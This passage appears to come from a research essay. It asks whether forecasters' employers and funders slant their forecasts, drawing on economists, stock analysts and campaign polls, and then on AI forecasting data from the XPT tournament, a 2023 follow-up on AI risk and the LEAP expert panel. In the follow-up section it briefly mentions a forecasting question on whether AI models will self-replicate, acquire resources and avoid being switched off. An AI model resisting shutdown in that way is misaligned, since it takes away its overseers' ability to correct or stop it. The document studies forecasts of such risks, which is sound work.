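Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economist Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange rate forecasts tilted towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito called these "wishful expectations". The two results are compatible because importers and exporters want the exchange rate to move in opposite directions, while Laster and colleagues had no similar division between firms that gain more and less from strong growth. A comparison by employer is unlikely to find a slant if the employers all want the same thing, and AI capability forecasts from labs and safety groups present the same difficulty.

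Some forecasters may make unusual forecasts because they are overconfident rather than to win publicity, as the economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann argued after studying forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. Laster and colleagues report that, in that study, 56 to 79 percent of a forecaster's deviation from the previous month's consensus turned out to be error. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individuals revise their forecasts too strongly when news arrives, including people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. Those people presumably have less publicity to win, which is a reason to doubt that the behavior is purely strategic.

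General overconfidence could explain why independents strayed more than twice as far as corporate economists only if overconfident people are also more likely to set up their own firms. That is quite possible, and the Blue Chip data can't rule it out. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect.

### Stock analysts whose bank sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, called the lead underwriter, to set the price and find buyers. The same bank employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy, and it may lose its next fee if one of them criticises the company.

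In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year of the offering. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of them, and analysts at other banks made 102. Michaely and Womack counted smaller partners in the offering as unaffiliated, because the lead underwriter is the one that investigates the company, sets the price and has its reputation at stake.

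A "buy" recommendation has no probability attached, so it can't have a Brier score. Michaely and Womack instead measured how the recommended shares performed against those of similar-sized companies.

| Period | Average return after lead underwriter's "buy" | Average return after another bank's "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
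| To three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| To six months after | +3.2% | +13.8% |
| To twelve months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap after a year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, industry and the timing and order of the recommendations. The first row shows that underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which suggests they were trying to support the price. The second row shows that investors trusted these recommendations somewhat less, though the difference was only marginally significant, and the later returns show that they should have trusted them much less.

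The underwriter's analysts made picks that did much worse than other banks' picks. The opposite result was plausible, because the underwriter had spent months examining the company and its analysts might have known more about it.

The banks that underwrite the most shares might also employ worse analysts, so Michaely and Womack compared each bank's "buy" recommendations for its own clients with its "buy" recommendations for other banks' clients. At 12 of 14 banks, the recommendations for other banks' clients did better. If each bank's result were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This design is useful because it holds the bank's general skill constant and changes only its interest in the company.

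Michaely and Womack admit, however, that their data don't settle whether the analysts were sincere. Companies may choose the bank that thinks most highly of them, and a bank that has worked on a sale for months may sincerely overrate the company. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals, and 23 thought that a deliberate conflict of interest was the better explanation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. These are only opinions about motives, so they deserve little weight, although the bankers were answering against their own interest. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, is more direct evidence of pressure. It set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

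*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that securities law made it too costly for companies to openly share good inside information, and that favourable research from their own bank was a credible way to signal it. The returns in Michaely and Womack's sample are hard to reconcile with this argument, since a credible signal of good news shouldn't be followed by a year of below-average returns.

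The effect is less consistent for numerical forecasts. Michaely and Womack cite two earlier studies. In one, affiliated analysts were more optimistic, but their earnings forecasts were as accurate on average as other analysts'. In the other, affiliated analysts' earnings estimates were significantly more optimistic. Perhaps analysts slant a "buy" label more readily than an earnings forecast, which can be checked against the company's next report.

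The measured effect of a conflict also depends on how a study defines affiliation. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out that analysts face pressure over companies their bank hopes to win as clients, as well as existing clients, and that banks earn fees from mergers and restructuring as well as from selling shares. If so, some of the analysts whom Michaely and Womack counted as independent also had conflicts. This would tend to shrink the gap between the two groups, so the true effect of a conflict may be larger than they measured.

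### Polls that campaigns pay for

A poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, so, as Morris (2026) notes, early polls are "wrong" only if people read them as forecasts. But polls taken shortly before an election can be compared with the result, and many have a sponsor who badly wants one side to win.

HuffPost (2015) compared 1,740 public polls by 191 pollsters with the results of the 2014 US elections for senators and governors. It grouped the polls by the pollster's party affiliation, and then by whether a candidate or party group had sponsored the poll. It calculated each poll's signed error, in percentage points, as the Republican lead in the poll minus the Republican lead in the vote.

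On average, the polls were 3.84 points too favourable to the Democrats. The error in that direction was 3.19 points for Republican pollsters and nearly 5 points for Democratic pollsters. Democratic pollsters' sponsored polls leaned 1.6 points further towards the Democrats than their unsponsored polls.

HuffPost explains that almost every pollster underestimated the Republicans that year, perhaps because of a late swing or a misjudgement about who would vote. The Republican pollsters' usual lean happened to offset part of that error, so these figures misleadingly make them look the least partisan. Compared with the average pollster, they leaned 0.65 points towards their own side, and Democratic pollsters roughly a point towards theirs. Earlier midterm elections showed much the same pattern.

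Morris observes from polls going back to 1998 that the direction of the shared error changes between elections. The 1,740 polls from one year are therefore much weaker evidence about which group is most accurate than the same number of polls with independent errors would be. In a year when Democrats did unexpectedly well, the Democratic pollsters would have looked like the careful ones.

*Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) uses 157 polls from the last 30 days before five Spanish elections between 1996 and 2011. The firm Sigma Dos, which polled mostly for the right-leaning newspaper *El Mundo*, consistently overestimated the conservative Popular Party. The government's own pollster showed no consistent lean towards either main party. This doesn't rule out a lean towards whichever party was in power, because both governed during those years and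 such a lean would have changed direction with the government and could have averaged out.

For polls that campaigns commission and then publish, estimates of the slant vary:

- Silver, in *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, puts it at about 3 points in the sponsor's favour in presidential races, and somewhat more in races for Congress and lower offices.
- 538's *How to read political polls in 2024* puts it at 4 or 5 points.
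- *Midterm maths* (2022), from *The Economist*'s election coverage, estimates that a poll for a partisan client overstates that party's lead by about 6.6 points.

The *Midterm maths* estimate adjusts for each polling firm's record, so it resembles Michaely and Womack's comparison of each bank with itself. Individual misses can be much larger. In a 2014 Republican primary in Virginia, a published internal poll showed Eric Cantor 34 points ahead, and he lost by 11.

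Published polls can be slanted without anyone falsifying them. Suppose a campaign takes four unbiased polls, whose leads scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 points, and publishes only the most favourable one. On average, the published poll will be about 4 points too favourable, which is as large as the slant that 538 reports. Silver describes campaigns selecting polls this way.

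Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained the internal polls of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, which were almost 5 points too favourable to Romney on average. Public polls erred in the same direction that year, but by less. This is only one campaign, but it counts against the view that private polls must be accurate because campaigns use them to make decisions. According to Good Morning America, nearly every credible campaign for statewide or congressional office commissions such polls to guide its strategy. Silver argues that a steady bias does little harm to that strategy, because a campaign whose polls are 5 points too favourable in every state will still send its advertising to roughly the right places. Campaign staff may also prefer not to bring the candidate bad news.

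Pollsters often work for several kinds of client, so anyone classifying polls by partisan interest has to decide whether to go by the sponsor or the polling firm. Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* classifies polls by sponsor, except those from one firm it treats as inherently Republican. Angert, Burkhardt and colleagues (2022) used both, classifying 705 polls of close Senate races in 2018 and 2022 by the sponsor, the firm, its website and the candidates it had worked for. Most polls in the last weeks of the 2018 campaign were nonpartisan, but in the last weeks of 2022 most were partisan, and pro-Republican polls outnumbered pro-Democratic ones by almost two to one. A simple average of polls could therefore have moved towards the Republicans even if no voter had changed their mind.

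Sponsored polls may also influence independent ones. Before a Democratic Senate primary in August 2026, polls affiliated with Abdul El-Sayed's campaign showed a double-digit lead, and several independent polls then showed something similar. El-Sayed won by one point. Washington Monthly (2026) raises the possibility that the independent pollsters were "herding", or adjusting or withholding results that don't fit the consensus. If that happened, comparing sponsored polls with independent ones would understate the sponsors' slant, because the independent polls would share some of it.

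### Solar power, where campaigners came closer

A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be more accurate than one without. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes an annual outlook that governments use for planning. According to a journal article covered by pv magazine, the editions from 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate on total energy demand but projected far too little renewable energy, especially solar power. DW reports that the 2010 outlook implied about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2017, and the actual figure was 315 gigawatts higher. The same outlook overestimated nuclear capacity by more than 110 gigawatts.

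Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, came closer than the IEA on solar capacity. In scenarios from around 2010, Greenpeace's highest figure for 2020 was 439 gigawatts, while the IEA's reference scenario had 30. Actual capacity reached about 773 gigawatts, so even Greenpeace's highest figure was more than 40% too low.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these were scenarios and nobody had to say which one they expected. Greenpeace also published a reference scenario with 80 gigawatts in 2020, and the IEA published a more ambitious one with 210. Either organisation can look more accurate, depending on which scenarios an analyst chooses. Enthusiasm for solar didn't guarantee accuracy. A 2017 scenario for fully renewable electricity from LUT University in Finland had 1,168 gigawatts in 2020, which was about 50% too high after only three years.

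The IEA's underestimates persisted. Its central scenario of 2016 projected 715 gigawatts of solar capacity for 2025, and REN21's *Renewables 2024* (2024) puts actual capacity at about 1,600 gigawatts by the end of 2023. But all of these projections concern one technology that grew unexpectedly fast. They can show that Greenpeace was closer on solar, but they provide very little evidence about whether campaigners generally forecast better than agencies.

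### What made these tests possible

The researchers relied on archives that others had built for commercial or journalistic reasons. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* identified the firm behind each forecast. First Call, the database that Michaely and Womack used, recorded the date, bank and analyst for every comment. Polling databases list the firm and the sponsor. If the forecasts had been anonymous, nobody could have added the affiliations afterwards.

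Outcomes also came quickly and from sources the forecasters didn't control. The US government publishes a first growth figure each January, share prices change daily, and election officials certify the votes.

Repeated forecasts mattered just as much. Four of the 38 long-serving Blue Chip firms beat the consensus between 1977 and 1986, and ten did between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods. About ten annual forecasts per firm were too few to distinguish skill from luck, and Laster and colleagues could see a difference between types of employer only by pooling many firms over twenty years. AI forecasts often resolve just as fast, but few named forecasters have answered the same kind of question for that long.

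## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced a small archive of this kind for AI forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of these risks or on existential risk in general.

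The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both while working in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

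The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It gives them a reason to think carefully, but no reason to avoid an error they expect everyone else to make.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds about AI. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert estimated a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 2.13%.

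### The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Both groups greatly underestimated four AI outcomes.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
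|---|---|---|
| Best score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. Experts had predicted that an AI would first win gold in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, about five and ten years too late.

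If each figure is read as the chance of progress at least this fast, an unbiased group should average about 50%, not 100%, over many such questions. If the four questions were independent, luck alone would produce an average as low as the experts' about one time in 25, and one as low as the superforecasters' about one time in 1,000. But they were far from independent, because all four depended on the same few years of progress in large language models. The evidence that either group generally underestimates progress in AI capabilities is therefore much weaker than those odds suggest.

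By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

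In all six cases, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Hydrogen experts have no obvious reason to promote an AI company or please an AI safety donor, so specialists may simply expect a lot of progress in their own field. Two climate questions are weak evidence for this, but it would explain the experts' higher AI forecasts without reference to who paid them.

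Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

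Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

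A trend line is a useful reference point for a study of affiliation because it isn't tied to any employer. If lab staff and safety researchers both forecast faster progress than the trend, and progress then follows the trend, comparing each group with the trend would reveal a shared tendency to overestimate progress that comparing the groups with each other would miss.

### Why experts and superforecasters do not stand for employers

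People qualify as superforecasters by their past accuracy, whatever their occupation, and the experts' occupations were also mixed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote the tournament report, which describes the experts as including AI researchers from leading industrial and academic labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. A researcher at an AI company and one at a donor-funded think tank may have opposite interests in a forecast about AI accidents, and an average over all the experts could conceal both interests.

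Critics have also questioned how much the experts knew about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the participant Peter McCluskey, who "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among them. This is one person's impression and conflicts with the organisers' description. But if McCluskey is even partly right, the group contained few people whose employer sells AI models, so its forecasts provide little evidence about frontier labs.

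The expert group overlaps with one likely source of bias, the effective altruism movement. According to the tournament report, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The two groups were similar in size, so more than four in five attendees were experts. Someone who suspects the movement of exaggerating AI risk could attribute the experts' higher forecasts to its influence.

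On the four AI outcomes, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts was about 15 points, while the gap in meetup attendance was 33 points. If attendance were the only thing that affected the forecasts, and the group figures were simple averages, attendees would have given the outcomes an average probability of about 51%, against 6% for everyone else. A difference that large is hard to believe, which suggests that something else also separated the groups. This calculation is rough because the share of attendees may have been higher among the AI experts than among experts in general.

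Attendance is also a poor measure of who employs or funds a forecaster. People who go to a meetup may work for a frontier lab, a bank or a university, and a researcher whose whole salary comes from Open Philanthropy may never have been to one. Attendance shows an interest in the movement's ideas, which could affect a forecast even if the forecaster has no financial tie to the movement.

Even if the experts had an interest in fast progress, their forecasts for these benchmarks were too low. This counts against the simple prediction that labs and safety groups overestimate capabilities. It doesn't rule out a slant towards fast progress, because without one the experts' forecasts might have been even lower. Such a slant would have made them more accurate in these years, just as the Republican pollsters' usual lean made them look careful in 2014.

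### What a regrouping would need

The tournament's data are well suited to a comparison by employer and funder because forecasting closed for everyone on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so no group could gain from answering later. Participants also drew on a common list of questions, but the organisers asked each of them to concentrate on an assigned selection, so an analyst would have to check which questions the groups had in common.

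The analyst would then need each participant's employer and funders as of the summer of 2022 rather than current ones, since someone who was at a university then may have moved to a frontier lab. The organisers are the obvious people to do this coding because they know who took part. They could publish results by category without naming anyone, provided that the categories were large enough to keep readers from guessing who was in them.

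That condition may be hard to meet. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, and dividing them among frontier labs, other companies, donor-funded groups and universities could leave just a few people in each category. Including superforecasters could enlarge the sample if the organisers also recorded their employers and funders, but most of them probably have no financial connection with AI.

The shortage of questions is a worse problem. Any comparison would rest mainly on the four AI outcomes in the table, plus a few other indicators of AI progress. All four outcomes concern capability rather than AI accidents, and labs and safety groups have the same incentive on capability questions. Regrouping the forecasts by employer could therefore show whose staff came closest to predicting the progress of 2022 to 2025, but it couldn't distinguish commercial hype from alarm.

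The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and covers a somewhat wider range of topics. It includes labour force participation in rich countries, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the last of these a 1% chance and experts 9%. Most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were too low to score usefully.

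### Near-term accuracy and long-run alarm

The organisers hoped that short-run results would help show whose long-run estimates deserve trust. They divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared each group's median estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate group was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. Every correlation between accuracy and a long-run risk estimate was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

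A real relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a fifth of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, that is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The choice of questions is another obstacle. In a post about future tournaments, the institute and its researcher Avital Morris note that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. When both groups expect the same result in 2030, that result can't show which group is right about 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about near-term AI than about AI risk, although AI experts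 generally expected particular capabilities somewhat sooner.

A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but it supports their estimate of extinction from AI only to the extent that the estimate depends on the speed of progress. Experts gave the benchmark outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, and gave extinction from AI about eight times as much. People can agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree completely about whether it will kill anyone, so the benchmarks alone are not a reliable tie-breaker between the two groups.

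Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report some evidence that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They propose that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If they are right, a forecaster with an accurate short-run record could still exaggerate the long-run danger.

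The same pattern could also be innocent, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. The data Karger and colleagues describe fit both explanations, so the absence of alarmist errors in short-run forecasts neither proves nor rules out alarmism in long-run ones.

They also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. This error is easier to score because those forecasts could be checked immediately. Perhaps the proponents mostly talk to people who share their worries. That would mean they misjudge what others believe, but it leaves open whether they are also wrong about AI.

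Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has avoided choosing between the groups. In an interview for episode *#200* of a podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that superforecasters may know too little about the subject and that experts may be biased towards seeing higher risks.

### The 2023 follow-up on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the institute brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. It defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

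Open Philanthropy funded the project and was directly involved in choosing the concerned participants. The Forecasting Research Institute began its search for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked more widely, including at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Rosenberg and colleagues state that Open Philanthropy staff had "either recommended or approved" the concerned experts. The institute describes the camp as people referred by those staff members and by the broader effective altruism community. The sceptics also received a reading list that Open Philanthropy staff had helped to choose.

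This recruitment method was reasonable for a project that needed capable advocates of the concerned view. Critics of the tournament had complained that the superforecasters never met such people. But the institute selected people partly for the forecast it wanted to study, so the camp does not represent AI experts, or even AI safety researchers. Several members also had strong public records on short-run questions, so they may forecast better than their colleagues.

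Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously since GPT-4 came out, so the sceptics' arguments account for little of the change. Each camp could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

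The participants and organisers then looked for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. For example, a concerned participant might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.1%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, as consistent beliefs require. By the project's standards, the question of whether this event will happen would be one of the most informative for a typical concerned participant.

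The project started with about 250 ideas and collected quick forecasts on 33 questions and longer ones on four. The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

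Much of the disagreement concerned what happens after AI becomes powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned camp's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The camps also disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They gave fairly similar chances of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics, using a broader definition that included large falls in population or wellbeing.

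For each camp, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was about a list of AI alignment researchers, and the sceptics' was about superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat such a change as evidence than that they would conform. Either way, if eleven people's forecasts depend on the views of the same few researchers, the forecasts aren't independent, and counting them separately would overstate how much their shared success or failure shows.

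The METR question could still test alarm better than anything that had resolved in the 2022 tournament by mid-2025. The camps disagree about it, with a median forecast of 25% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. If the answer is yes, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.56 and 0.98, and the sceptics will have made a large reassurance error. If it is no, the scores will be 0.06 and 0.0001. Either way, one such question can't settle much.

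Most of the project's questions resolve by 2030, when the two camps can be compared over a larger set. Because the camps were chosen for their opposite views on catastrophe, a better score for the sceptics would not show that Open Philanthropy's money had biased anyone. An analyst testing for that bias would have to compare people with and without such funding who started from similar views. The data files in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* identify participants by alias and camp, so outsiders can't add their employers and funders.

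## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute did record where forecasters work in its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is the closest existing dataset to what a comparison by employer and funder needs. The institute has surveyed the same people almost every month since June 2025, asking five or six questions each time, and plans to continue for at least three years.

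Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts include 20 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

Panellists see each question's resolution rule and any past figures before they answer. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. The questions cover investment and electricity use, AI capabilities, adoption, effects on society such as incidents and lost jobs, and broad scenarios for the technology. The answers could therefore show whether a group's forecasts lean in different directions on capabilities and harm.

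### How the institute records affiliation

Each expert states a main affiliation on joining, and Murphy and colleagues classify people by that answer. If they found someone through well-cited computer science papers but that person now works at a leading lab, the person counts as industry. Some panellists will change jobs over three years, so the institute would need to ask again, ideally in every survey.

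The panel has a separate category for employees of a "top AI lab". Murphy and colleagues defined these labs as the ten that made the 20 models trained with the most computing power, according to a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. (Elsewhere they call them the "top 20 AI labs", apparently by mistake.) This definition is close to the usual meaning of a frontier lab, although it would exclude a company that trained an excellent model with relatively little computing power.

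The definition of effective altruist (EA) affiliation is much broader. An expert counts as EA-affiliated if at least one of these is true:

- EA money funds them or their employer, or did so in the past
- they have endorsed EA in public
- they describe themselves as EA-affiliated or EA-adjacent
- their work focuses on EA, AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks

Murphy and colleagues call these criteria permissive and say they wanted an upper bound. This suited their purpose of checking whether people close to the movement were distorting the overall results, but the criteria are too broad for a study of funders.

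Taken literally, the first criterion would count as EA-affiliated every professor at a university where one research centre once had an EA grant, and the whole staff of a lab with an early EA investor. It could even include the entire panel. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create LEAP, and that money may help pay the experts' fees. Only 14.3% of the original list of experts counted as EA-affiliated, so whoever did the coding must have read the criterion more narrowly. Anyone repeating the work would need to know the exact rule they used.

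The last criterion does not depend on funding, so a government scientist who studies AI safety meets it without ever having received an EA grant. The group therefore mixes people who are paid by EA donors, people who share the movement's ideas and people who study the subjects it prioritises.

This mixture could hide an effect of funding. Suppose EA funding raised people's forecasts of harm by 10 percentage points, and 40% of the EA-affiliated experts had such funding. If the other 60% forecast like everyone else, the EA-affiliated group's forecasts would average only 4 points higher. The mixture could also make funding appear to have an effect when it has none, because people who choose to study existential risk probably expect more harm than average, whoever pays them.

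Recording the answers to the four criteria separately would solve most of this. An analyst would also have to separate lab employees who are EA-affiliated from those who are not, because a safety researcher at a frontier lab may have more in common with a safety charity's staff than with the lab's sales team.

### Who answered

EA affiliates were far more willing to join than lab staff. Murphy and colleagues compare the experts they originally set out to recruit with those who completed the first survey:

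| Group | Share of original list | Share of respondents | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-affiliated | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

These figures imply that EA affiliates were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other experts, and lab staff about 0.4 times as likely. Both ratios are rough because the institute later widened its search and let invitees recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. If EA affiliates mostly recommended one another, those recommendations explain part of their larger share.

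Industry as a whole was hard to recruit. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's expanded list, 57 took part, or about 3.5%, compared with about 11% of policy researchers and 8.5% of both computer scientists and economists. Industry staff also seem to have missed more surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the second survey, lists 57 industry respondents, or 75% of the industry members who answered any of the first three surveys. The figure for economists is 88%.

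Murphy and colleagues correct for uneven response by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Everyone starts with the same weight. The analyst raises the weights of lab staff until their share matches the target, then does the reverse for EA affiliates, whose weights are lowered. Because the second adjustment changes the lab staff's share again, the analyst repeats both until all the shares are close to their targets. The panel also adjusts for age, gender, continent, education and years of experience, and gives each of the four professions equal weight. The average lab employee ends up with about twice the weight of the average respondent, and the average EA affiliate with less than half the weight of the average respondent.

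Reweighting to lower EA affiliates' share from 28% to 12% hardly changed the overall forecasts, but this is only weak evidence that they forecast much like the other experts. The reweighting moves an average forecast by only 16% of the gap between the two groups' averages. If EA affiliates gave an event a probability 20 points higher than the other experts did, the overall average would fall by only about 3 points.

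Reweighting groups also can't correct for who answered within each group. If the lab employees who joined were unusually worried about AI, doubling their weight would give them more influence on the panel's overall results, but the panel's estimate of lab opinion would be no more accurate. This selection matters more than the groups' relative sizes when comparing groups.

### Similar forecasts from different professions

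Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The gaps were small and rarely statistically significant.

The experts still disagreed widely. Where the survey asked for a range of outcomes, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The experts' professions explained little of that disagreement.

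Employers and funders could explain more of the variation in forecasts than profession does, because people in the same profession may work for organisations with opposite interests. The policy group includes staff from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI, and from the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. If one organisation's staff overestimated incidents and the other's underestimated them, the errors could offset each other in the policy group's median. The industry group is also mixed, since only about a quarter of its members work at the five leading companies.

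Groups with similar median forecasts can also differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose everyone in one group gives an event a 50% chance, while half of another group say 10% and half say 90%. Both groups have a median of 50%, so their medians err in the same direction by the same amount. But whether or not the event happens, the first group's average Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.41, where lower is better.

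### Where events have overtaken the forecasts

Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides most of the evidence on the early surveys. Todd, a panellist, compares his own forecasts and the panel's with events up to October 2026. The institute's posts on later surveys add two more questions.

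| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
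| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Respondents forecast the highest score any model will have reached. That score can't go down, so the median expert's forecast for 2030 will almost certainly be between 19 and 25 points too low, and the median member of the public's between 44 and 50 points too low.

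Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. The institute could already check whether lab staff and EA affiliates were more common in that group than in the rest of the panel.

The coding result is less reliable. It comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from it that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That expert had not expected 33% until the end of 2030. But a reader's comment under the post notes that the hard section had just 15 problems, so solving one more adds almost seven points. The gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. Taking the best score among many models also rewards lucky runs, which makes everyone's forecasts look too low. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the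 end of 2025, perhaps because the set of problems changes.

The panel did better on the length of software tasks, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long they take human experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI could handle tasks of up to 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The forecasts for December may therefore prove too low, but perhaps not enormously so, since by October Todd expected only about 6 hours by the end of the year.

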